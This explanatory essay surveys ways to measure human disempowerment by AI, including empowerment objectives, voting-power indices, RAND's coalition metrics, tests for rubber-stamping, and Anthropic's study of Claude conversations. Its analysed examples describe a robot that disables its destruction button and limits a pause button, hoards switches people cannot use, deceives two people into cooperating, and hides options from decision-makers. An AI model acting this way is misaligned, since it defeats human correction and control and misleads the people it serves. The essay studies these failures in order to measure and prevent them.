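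For example, suppose there are two moments, no discounting, and η and ρ are both 1. If P is 2 at both moments, L is 1 bit. If P is 3 at the first moment and 1 at the second, L is only 0.68 bits, although P has the same total. A permanent loss of power lowers L before it happens, because it lowers P at every later moment. L therefore reflects the concern about irreversible disempowerment better than P does.

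But L is only as accurate as the forecast behind it. An office could compute something like P from a model of present conditions, but to compute L, it would have to predict what institutions and AI systems will do for generations. L also depends heavily on γ. At 0.99 per year, a moment a century away counts 37% as much as today, and one five centuries away counts less than 1% as much.

### AI systems that try to increase human power

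Researchers designed these totals mainly as objectives for AI systems, and the idea of using empowerment as an objective is older than the concern about bystanders. In 2020, Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wanted. Because empowerment is hard to compute, they roughly approximated it by measuring how widely the final states vary when the person acts at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues used effective empowerment instead. They tested their assistants in the cooking game Overcooked and in harder versions of Du and colleagues' simulated rooms.

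*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant that suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer accepts or rejects. Training teaches the assistant to write the predictable parts, which give the programmer little influence, and to leave the real choices to the programmer. The training data covered 4,138 programming problems, and in the simulated tests another language model stood in for the programmer. The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* goes much further, calling an AI that seeks only to empower others the pure form of friendly AI. These projects mostly involve helping one person, which makes them vulnerable to the bystander problem.

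Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI system, which they call a robot, that favours actions leading to a higher L but doesn't always take the best one. They recommend this "soft" maximisation because L will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that pushed L as high as possible might sacrifice those aspects.

The robot asks for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's goal-attainment capability is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, the capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because of the delay and the extra chances for the person to make a mistake. The robot eventually obeys, even though it is rewarded for preserving options, because a choice that never takes effect gives the person no power.

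The robot would also commit in advance to how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better if they know what each order will do. It normally splits money equally between two people, but this depends on how money turns into power. If power grows with the square of a person's share, the robot may give everything to one of them. Political influence could plausibly work like that, for instance if a small donation achieves nothing and a large one buys a meeting with a minister.

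It is less clear whether the robot accepts correction. Heitzig and Potham find that it will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because its permanent absence would leave people with less power. In a numerical example where the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 on the model's scale, it keeps the pause button working only while the chance that the person will press it is below about 9% at each step. This is worrying because people are most likely to want to stop a system when something has gone wrong, and a system that overestimates its usefulness would then have the strongest reason to prevent them.

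The same reasoning can make the robot paternalistic. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but using it removes nearly all the others. With a typical setting, the robot hands over the pill only if it estimates that the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million at each step. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but a robot could apply the same calculation to debt, alcohol or a dangerous sport.

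### When the system gains power too

An AI system can raise human power while gaining even more power for itself. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens a series of boxes of switches, each controlling a different feature of the world. Suppose every box contains five switches, two with labels that people can read and three with labels that only the robot can read. The robot gives people the two they can read and keeps the other three, because handing over switches that people cannot use would only delay opening the next box. After ten boxes, people control 20 features and the robot controls 30.

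The robot does not use its switches in this version because that would also take time. If the next box opens only after somebody has flipped the remaining switches, the robot will flip them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that research could work the same way if an AI system shares all its findings but only the system can understand some of them. The online discussion of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a similar possibility for software, that interfaces will increasingly suit AI systems instead of people.

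Human power goes up with every box, so P and L both improve. Yet people hold only 40% of the control, which is relative disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether the robot's gains are a problem if people also gain. The gains might not be a problem if people could reliably take the switches back. A monitor should at least publish the power of AI systems next to that of people. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes a way to estimate AI power, developed for evaluating what such agents can do.

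The robot may also deceive people to raise their measured power. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their only goal. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. If only one defects, that person succeeds for certain and the other has a 1/3 chance. Someone who expects the other to defect therefore does better by cooperating, so the robot can get both to cooperate by falsely persuading each that the other will defect. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is then −1.83, compared with −3.32 if their beliefs are correct and only one defects.

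Both people may like the result, at least on average, but people do not control a society that an AI system manages through false beliefs. Goal-attainment power misses this because it counts success whether or not people understand how it came about. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for gaps between what people believe about each other and what others actually do. The penalty would be separate from the power measure, which suggests that human power alone is not a sufficient objective.

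Two of their other proposals look more useful against gradual disempowerment. One is to make the robot assume that it may break down or turn against people at any time, which gives it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. The other is to use human power as a constraint. An assistant could do its best for its own user, but only through actions not expected to reduce long-term aggregate power below its present level. That would give bystanders some protection without requiring the assistant to work for everyone. Heitzig and Potham warn that sometimes no available action may satisfy this constraint.

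### From a locked door to an institution

The evidence for almost all of this behaviour is mathematical analysis or informal argument. The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham reports one kind of simulation, in which a robot and one simulated human share a small grid and a locked door separates the human from part of it. The robot has no information about where the human wants to go and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

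This is a good result, given that the robot was not told to open doors. But the simulation had only one human, so it could not test how the robot shares power between people or whether it harms bystanders. It also had no pause button and no way for the robot to gain from keeping something for itself. The 2026 paper adds no experiments.

According to a comment on *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (Davidson and MacAskill, 2026), Heitzig has also tried the idea informally on a current language model. The model's standing instructions contained the equations and told it to increase human power but not to maximise it. It could discuss the purpose well, but it frequently told people that it was trying to maximise human empowerment. Heitzig is not convinced that the model acts on the instructions, and would prefer to hard-code the part of an AI system that makes decisions.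 One informal trial proves little, but it shows that putting a formula in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

A bank or a ministry is much harder to model than a room with a key, because it contains thousands of people who have different goals and change their behaviour when they lose out. Yang and colleagues' bystander keeps heading for its goal by the shortest path, however often the assistant blocks it. Real employees might complain, organise or get an assistant of their own, which could reduce the harm or start an arms race. Heitzig and Potham offer a way to combine separate calculations for separate groups of people, but it is meant for groups that rarely interact, unlike the departments of a ministry.

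Heitzig and Potham worry that a "convenient" but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking about how people behave. A statistics office could use such a model too, but an AI system rewarded according to the model could also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

Even with a perfect model, P would poorly reflect the power that voters have together in a democracy, because it starts from what each person can achieve separately. One voter among millions can achieve almost nothing alone, however faithfully the government follows the vote. Heitzig and Potham mention the option of also scoring groups' power to reach shared goals, but they do not develop it.

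## How can control over a collective decision be measured?

Suppose 101 people vote on whether their town should build a bridge, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. One person's vote changes the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.08. With a million voters, the probability is about 0.0008. Yet the voters together fully determine the result, since nobody else has a say.

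Individual scores do not add up to that joint control. In the vote of 101, switching from no to yes raises the chance of a bridge from about 46% to 54%, which gives each voter about 0.0046 bits of empowerment and all 101 a total of 0.46 bits. A million voters also have a total of 0.46 bits, because each score shrinks as fast as the electorate grows. But the voters as a group have 1 bit, since together they fully decide whether the bridge is built, so the sum leaves out more than half of their control. A measure of human control over boards, parliaments or elections therefore has to score groups directly.

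### The chance of casting the deciding vote

The figure of 0.08 is each voter's *Penrose–Banzhaf index*, the probability that one vote changes the result if everyone else votes at random. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965, according to *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007). For a small group, anyone can calculate it by counting. In a committee of five with majority rule, the other four members can vote in 16 ways. Six of these are ties, so each member's index is 6/16, or 0.375.

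The index is most useful when votes have different weights. Suppose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, and a motion needs more than half of the shares. Any two of them can pass it, so all three have an index of 0.5. If the smallest shareholder is a fund run by an AI system and the other two are people, the fund has as much voting power as either person, even though its shareholding looks negligible.

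Penrose was interested in bodies like the Council of the European Union, where each minister votes on behalf of a whole country. A citizen's chance of deciding how their country votes shrinks with the square root of its population. To give all citizens the same influence, a country with four times the population of another should have twice the voting power. In principle, one could use the same method to trace human influence through any chain of representatives.

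Like empowerment, the index describes what people could do. *Voting in the European Union*, another analysis of the Council, stresses that the index measures potential rather than actual voting power.

### When voters think alike

Real people do not vote at random. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch works out what happens when a common influence, such as a church, an ideology or a person who dominates the media, pushes them all in the same direction. Kirsch represents this "common belief" by a number Z between −1 and 1, and each person votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2.

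If Z is 0.2, everyone has a 60% chance of voting yes. In the vote with 101 voters, the chance that one vote decides the result drops from 8% to 1%. With a million voters, even a 51% chance of voting yes makes a tie practically impossible. The index is therefore very sensitive to the assumption of random voting, which Kirsch considers questionable for many real votes. If a million people voted independently and at random, the average margin of victory would be about 800 votes, and few national elections are that close.

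One remedy is to treat every value of Z as equally likely. Each of the 101 voters then has a 1 in 101 probability of deciding the result, so the probabilities add up to 1. For a simple majority vote, this gives the same answer as the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which divides one unit of power among the members. The index is convenient for reporting the human share of power. Three humans on a committee with two AI systems would have 60%, and two humans with three AI systems would have 40%.

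AI systems may think much more alike than people do, especially if they are copies of one model. Suppose the two AI systems on the committee are copies that always vote the same way. Together they decide the result unless all three humans agree, so the pair's Penrose–Banzhaf index is 0.75 and each human's falls from 0.375 to 0.25. If a third copy then replaces one of the humans, the copies win every vote and the two remaining humans each have an index of zero. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) makes the similar point that if all citizens of a country vote the same way, one citizen's power shrinks in proportion to the population instead of its square root.

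Different AI systems could also agree to act together. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of binding agreements, points out that software agents can easily bind themselves to a promise, for example by putting down a deposit that they forfeit if they leave the group. Agents that bargain for different owners could form a coalition that benefits its members but acts as a cartel toward everyone else. An analyst could not detect such an arrangement from a list of committee members and would need to study how the systems vote.

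### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux's model, which RAND published in April 2026, starts from groups instead of single voters. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a collective decision if they all agree. It is minimal if no member can be dropped. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, which concerns which groups are able to decide
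- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, which here means how many of their members are human

In a committee of five where any three members can settle a vote, 16 of the 31 possible groups are decisive. The ten groups of exactly three are minimal, meaning they would no longer be decisive if they lost a member. In this example, AI systems then replace the human members one at a time.

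| Humans | AI systems | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the minimal size is three, there are 16 decisive coalitions, and each member belongs to six of the ten minimal ones. Only the composition of these coalitions changes. The most important step is from three humans to two, because the humans can then no longer decide without an AI system, while the AI systems can decide without any human.

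The number of all-human coalitions can be misleading. It drops most at the first replacement, from ten to four, even though humans still have four votes out of five. The problem is worse in larger groups. In an assembly of 61 humans and 40 AI systems, where any 51 members can pass a law, humans have a comfortable majority, but fewer than one in a quintillion of the minimal coalitions is all human. Publishing that fraction would cause needless alarm. It is more informative to ask whether any all-human coalition exists, and how many humans could defect and still leave one. In this assembly, up to ten could.

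Under plain majority rule, counting members gives the same information as analyzing coalitions, with much less effort. Analyzing coalitions is more useful under complicated rules, such as those with two chambers, weighted votes or vetoes.

### Getting something done and stopping it

A group may be able to prevent decisions without being able to make any. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed both kinds of power, along with the power of the whole body to act. Analysts of the European Union still use this last measure, which *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* describes as the probability that a body would approve a randomly chosen issue. It is the number of decisive coalitions divided by the number of possible combinations of yes votes, including none. For the committee of five, it is 16/32, or 50%, under majority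 rule and 1/32, or about 3%, under unanimity.

Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's rules nearly immobilised it from the start, and that adding members made this worse. A simple count that ignores abstentions supports this. Originally, a resolution needed the votes of all five permanent members and at least two of the six others, which gives a power to act of 2.8%. After the Council was enlarged, a resolution needed all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others, which gives 2.6%.

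This distinction matters for proposals to keep a human veto. Suppose the committee has two humans and three AI systems, and a new rule requires at least one human to agree to any decision. The all-AI coalition is no longer decisive, but the other nine minimal coalitions still are. The committee's power to act falls only slightly, from 50% to 47%, so the rule seems to protect humans without much hindering decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum human participation in high-stakes areas. Under this rule, however, the two humans still need the support of at least one AI system to pass anything, so they can block a bad change but cannot by themselves reverse one that has already happened.

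A formal right to overrule a decision can also add very little power. Coleman calculated that the US Congress's ability to override a presidential veto probably contributed only 6.6% of the country's total power to pass laws.

A veto is weaker still when the change does not need a collective decision. Coleman linked the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution to a community's limited power to act. One person can pollute a river, but nearly everyone must cooperate to keep it clean. Automation can work the same way. If five rival firms are each free to replace their staff, and none can afford to hold back unless the other four do, only a coalition of all five can prevent the change. Even if every member of that coalition is human, so that its composition looks perfect, the staff can still lose their jobs.

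The online essay *human empowerment in an ai society* describes several types of disempowerment, including one in which a system settles into a result that no participant wanted, such as an endless arms race. The RAND metrics can detect this type, but only if the analyst asks who could stop the process, not just who runs each firm, and notices that stopping it would take an unrealistically large group.

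### Three ways to lose control

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could reduce people's collective control. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and change who belongs to the decisive groups. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

The first two are easy to see in a committee. If two members of an all-human committee of five leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The minimal size falls from three to two, although every coalition is still all human. If two AI systems join the original five humans, a majority is four out of seven. The minimal size rises to four, and only 5 of the 35 minimal coalitions are all human. When an AI system takes a human's seat, one member leaves and another joins, so the effects on size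 cancel out, which is why size was no help in the table above.

Agenda control is much harder to detect because the voting rule and the voters can stay the same. Suppose five people choose among the town's four possible projects, but software first narrows the list to two and leaves out the clinic, which four of the five want. All ten minimal winning coalitions still consist only of humans, so counting them shows no change, but no combination of votes can produce a clinic.

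Metrics would therefore miss the loss if they were computed from the voting rule alone, but they can detect it if the analyst treats the shortlist as part of the decision. A clinic then needs both a place on the shortlist and three votes, so every coalition that can secure one includes the software. The number of all-human coalitions that can secure a clinic drops from ten to zero. If any three members may add an option to the shortlist, the number returns to ten. This is a good argument for giving people that right, but they can use it only if they know what is missing. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux called agenda control "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options an AI system has excluded.

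Software can also control an outcome by setting the order in which options are compared. Suppose one voter ranks the library first, then the clinic, then the footbridge. A second ranks the clinic first, then the footbridge, then the library, and a third ranks the footbridge first, then the library, then the clinic. Two out of three prefer the library to the clinic, the clinic to the footbridge, and the footbridge to the library. If the voters compare two projects and then put the winner against the third, whichever project enters last wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, even though every voter sees every option and votes sincerely.

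The size of a shortlist gives a rough idea of how much of a decision has moved from people to software. A panel that picks one of 100 job applicants makes a choice worth 6.6 bits. If software first cuts the list to five, the panel's choice is worth 2.3 bits and the software's cut accounts for the other 4.3. But this does not show that the panel has lost control. The software may have picked the same five people the panel would have shortlisted, and few managers feel disempowered when human assistants prepare shortlists for them.

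A better test is to change the panel's criteria and see whether the shortlist changes accordingly. An auditor could also randomly sample decisions, have a separate team look for options the software left out, and count how often the panel prefers one of them. This would be slow and expensive, and it would not work if the separate team used the same software. But it would give direct evidence about agenda control, which a vote count cannot. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop benchmarks that measure, among other things, when AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people.

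Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler signs, such as how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. The last two could show when agenda control is likely. Override rates are less useful here, because people who have never heard of an option cannot override its omission.

The military may already have a version of this problem. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a policy research institute, warns that corrupt data or a misaligned model can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. The commander has the same authority as before but makes decisions based on a picture of the battlefield that software has put together.

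### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the loss of collective control, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They intend it as a reference point that a government or organisation can use to monitor how far it is from an irreversible loss.

By itself, this condition does not distinguish rule by AI from rule by a few humans. The coalition could be one AI system, a dictator, three generals or even everybody. If twelve friends decide everything unanimously, the only minimal coalition is all twelve, but each person has a veto and nobody has lost control. The condition also misses some cases of total loss. In the last row of the committee table, no humans are left, but there are ten minimal coalitions instead of one. If the five AI systems are independent, the committee has not reached the formal end state even though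 people have no say.

In the interview, Boudreaux describes a narrower situation, in which AI systems are in control. This would be hard to reverse because the systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are good reasons to worry, but they depend on who is in the coalition and what everyone else can still do, not on there being only one coalition.

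The composition metric separates AI rulers from human ones, but it ignores how many people hold control, so rule by three generals would score as 100% human. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI could let a small elite gain de facto control over political and economic decisions, perhaps through gradual changes rather than a coup. To detect that outcome, an analyst would have to compare the size of the minimal coalitions with the number of people the decisions affect. A report on collective control should therefore publish both the size and the composition of these coalitions.

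It is also not always obvious which participants in a decision should count as human. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature of millions of personal AI systems, each trained on one citizen's beliefs and preferences. A system could ask its owner to vote directly on the issues they cared about most. The members would all be AI systems, but the legislature's decisions might reflect more human influence than those of a parliament of a few hundred politicians.

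The sensible way to classify a proxy is by whether its vote changes when its owner's opinion does. But even proxies that mostly pass this test could share a small bias, especially if one company trained them all. Suppose a million citizens are evenly divided on a law, and a flaw in the training makes each proxy 51% likely to vote yes instead of 50%. If the proxies otherwise vote independently, the expected result is 510,000 to 490,000, and the law is practically certain to pass, even though each citizen would find their own proxy almost perfectly faithful.

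### Decisions without a voting rule

Moon and Boudreaux think their metrics apply to many decision-making processes. A committee has a written rule, so an analyst can list its decisive coalitions without observing any votes. Markets have no such rule, although Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice, like voting, as a form of explicit control.

One approach is to ask who could force a change by withdrawing. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, and each contributes $10 a week towards its fixed costs of $9,000 a week. The shop makes a weekly profit of $1,000, so it starts to lose money if 101 customers leave. Any 101 customers are then a minimal coalition, at least for deciding whether the shop can carry on as it is.

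Now suppose AI-run businesses become the main customers and people contribute only $800 of the $10,000. If every human customer left, the shop's weekly profit would fall from $1,000 to $200. No all-human coalition could therefore force it to change, although people can still buy whatever they like there. In this example, all-human coalitions lose that power once the human contribution falls below the $1,000 profit, well before it reaches zero. A similar calculation could show how many workers would have to strike to stop production at a partly automated factory.

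The analyst now needs a model of the shop's costs and of how its owner would respond, because the owner might give in long before the shop lost money, or might find new customers. So two analysts could study the same shop and list different coalitions, which could not happen with a written voting rule.

Even if 101 people could change a decision by acting together, they might not do so. A committee's members sit in the same room, but a shop's customers mostly don't know each other and have no easy way to agree on a demand. Counting a coalition as decisive when it could never organise itself exaggerates people's control. Past boycotts and strikes offer some evidence about how many people are needed and how often that many manage to act together. But people are more likely to start a strike when they expect to win, so the record will tend to make collective action look more effective than it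 would be in other cases.

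## When does handing work to AI reduce human control?

Most proposed measures, like counting the humans in a coalition, track who takes part, such as the share of code that AI writes or the share of decisions it makes. These counts are ambiguous as measures of human control. If AI wrote everyone's code, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines, many people would welcome the help without necessarily losing control of anything important.

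Suppose a florist and a bookseller both run their shops on software written entirely by AI. The florist cannot program, but now gets exactly the booking system they describe, and any change they ask for is ready by the afternoon. The bookseller used to write their own software, but the AI's code has grown to 200,000 lines that they have never read. It sometimes garbles invoices, and every change they request breaks something else. The florist has more control than before and the bookseller has less, even though AI writes all the code in both shops.

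It therefore helps to measure an AI system's influence and a person's control separately. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a system that can act only by advising someone. It defines the person's power as what they can still secure for themselves, and the system's power as how far it could move the world from where the person would otherwise take it. The system's power must be zero when the advice makes no difference, and when the person always complies, it must be as great as if the system acted directly. The florist's assistant could have a lot of power in this sense while the florist's own power also rises.

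The person's loss is the gap between what they could have attained at the start and what they actually attain. This measure would detect the bookseller's problem but not relative disempowerment, because it doesn't include how much power others gain.

### Testing control directly

*A few quick thoughts* recommends supplementing figures on AI use with other evidence, such as interviews with users, and suggests several signs that users have lost control.

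One sign of reduced control is that people cannot predict what the system will do, because they will then struggle to decide when to stop it. An examiner could test this by showing the florist twenty new bookings and asking how the software will handle each one. Good predictions would not prove that the florist has control, since a prisoner may know exactly when the guards will lock the doors.

Prediction is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that a person who gives an agent a goal also gives it some choice in how to pursue that goal. If the agent's methods depart from the goal, it may alter data, delete files or waste resources, and a small mistake can spread quickly through connected systems. An examiner would therefore have to ask about the agent's methods as well as its results.

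Another test is whether people can produce a particular result they intended. An artist with a definite picture in mind can work towards it, but someone who prompts an image generator mostly chooses among whatever comes out. The examiner would need to record the intention beforehand, because people easily persuade themselves that they wanted what they got. Judges could then try to match ten finished pictures to ten written intentions. Guessing would produce one correct match on average, so seven or eight would be good evidence that the artists had control, even if AI generated the pictures.

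People can also report whether they feel in control. This is the easiest test to run, but it fails when people do not realise they have been misled.

### Planted errors and rubber stamps

The post's remaining test checks for rubber-stamping, where people approve whatever the AI recommends. The examiner sends reviewers some cases they should reject and counts how many they approve.

This is much more informative than counting how often people override the system. Suppose two loan officers each review 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. One officer overrides exactly those 20. The other overrides 20 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one error. Both have an override rate of 2%. The rate can also fall because the system has become more accurate and people have less to correct.

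Planted errors distinguish the two officers, but the test needs a fair number of them. If an officer catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If a whole department catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, because an officer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss a credit score that is subtly unfair to one group of applicants.

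A reply to the post points out that the test will be biased towards failures that are expected and easy to plant, and will miss institutional reasons for not acting. Staff may notice an error but say nothing because of legal liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly. If the loan officers flag 18 of 20 planted errors but the bank corrects only five before paying out, the officers' catch rate is 90% and the bank's is 25%. The bank's rate is the better measure of control. To find it, the examiner would have to follow each error past the reviewer and keep the test secret from managers, while making sure no customer is harmed.

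Institutions may also cut back on human review because the cost of finding each error rises as AI improves. If a check takes five minutes and one output in 20 is wrong, a careful reviewer spends 100 minutes for each error found. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer spends more than 83 hours. According to research described in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently careful rises sharply as errors become rarer. A rational manager may then delay adopting the better system, drop the review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

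Regularly planting errors could help, because reviewers who expect one case in 50 to be a test have a reason to keep looking. But the results would then be weak evidence about reviewers who never face such tests.

Reviewers may also become worse at the job. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that people in highly automated work gradually become less able to detect errors and resist conforming, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. It also cites work on public administration by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because an official can be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine. A law that only required human approval could therefore leave the machine in control.

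### What if every AI system served its user faithfully?

These tests are meant to detect failures in the relationship between people and the systems that work for them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether people would lose control at all if that relationship were sound. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment had not directly addressed.

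The objection is that people can delegate everything and stay in control, provided each AI system faithfully serves its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. For example, shareholders could have AI representatives that vote on their behalf, watch the company's managers and warn of any change that would weaken the shareholders' position. The shareholders could then stop following the business entirely. They would not have to cooperate with one another, as long as each wanted to keep their own power and took good advice. Faithful AI would also have to cost little more than other AI, or people who insisted on it would fall behind.

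This is a strong argument, but it applies only to people who have something for a representative to defend. A worker with no savings, whose labour nobody needs, could have a perfectly faithful representative and still have very little power. The argument therefore makes it likely only that some humans, not necessarily most, would stay in control.

Duvenaud accepts that faithful AI might be enough, but doubts it would solve problems in which everyone loses unless they cooperate. Suppose several small states in an arms race each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. A state with a less sophisticated diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. Duvenaud says the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together,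 and is not certain of the answer.

Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. The monkeys have honest human advocates, but they cannot always earn as much as humans who work for themselves, and these advocates gradually become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid for the land and the government taxes it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The comparison depends on the advocates earning less, so if a faithful AI system could invest as well as any other, the wealth of the person it represents might keep pace with the economy.

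Dependence is a separate problem. *human empowerment in an ai society* argues that when a central organisation does things for people, they have less reason to understand how things work or to use the power they still have. Because the arrangement is convenient, they lose that power in practice even though they keep it in principle. A faithful representative could make this worse, because the better it does its job, the less reason the people it represents have to check on it, and they might not notice if it later started to fail.

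Measurement could help settle part of this dispute, which depends largely on whether keeping AI faithful to its owners is a one-time or a continuing expense. Suppose two firms are the same size, and one spends 10% of its value on making sure that its AI serves the owners. If both then grow at the same rate, the careful firm stays at 90% of its rival's size. If it instead supervises the AI continually, and this slows its growth from 5% a year to 3%, it will be 38% of its rival's size after 50 years and 15% after a century. Economists could compare similar firms that do and do not require human approval, and see whether the difference in growth persists. If it does, that would support the argument from competition.

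An experiment could address Duvenaud's crux more directly. Groups of people would play a bargaining game in which everybody gains from a deal but each player is tempted to break it. Each player would have a faithful AI negotiator, and researchers would vary how capable the negotiators were. If better negotiators led to more lasting deals, that would favour Greenblatt's side. If each negotiator followed its player's instructions perfectly but the groups did worse, tests of individual control would look reassuring even as people lost control as a group.

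### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper published in January 2026, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from a week in December 2025. The researchers were from the ACS Research Group, the University of Toronto and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature when they don't really hold that view, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

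A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a doctor creates this potential by controlling a patient's access to medicine and shaping how the patient understands their illness, even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot would count as severe. The table shows approximate rates from *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the study.

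| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but the researchers estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

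The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every case except the severe ones. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Some of the model's errors were obvious. It was supposed to find people who treated Claude as their master, but it also flagged people who made Claude call them "Master".

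Users in the worrying cases rarely pushed back, and most had asked for the response they got. Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by confirming what they already suspected, often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. The potential to distort their actions came mostly from complete scripts, such as a break-up message ready to send.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

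### Which conversations carry the most risk

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% both for society and culture and for health care and wellness. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The low figure for software fits the idea that AI can write most of the code without taking away anyone's control, but it is weak evidence. The first filter removed purely technical conversations, and the instructions for rating actions put help with technical tasks under "none". The bookseller who no longer understands their own software would therefore probably have counted as having no problem.

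### The trend over time and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the sample. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer but fell again by the end of the period.

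A change in topics cannot fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rates rose gradually over several months. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or newer models may make fewer basic mistakes, so personal conversations would be a larger share of the conversations that people rate. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is not yet evidence that people in general are losing control.

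For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a judgment that was not their own, probably because many of them expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. This is a serious problem for any measure based on self-reports, because the people an assistant has misled most may be among the most satisfied.

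It could also be a problem for training. Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, software that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers the model scored highest made little difference to how common disempowering answers were. Ordinary training of this kind may therefore not make the problem worse, but it does not reliably fix it.

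### Lasting skills

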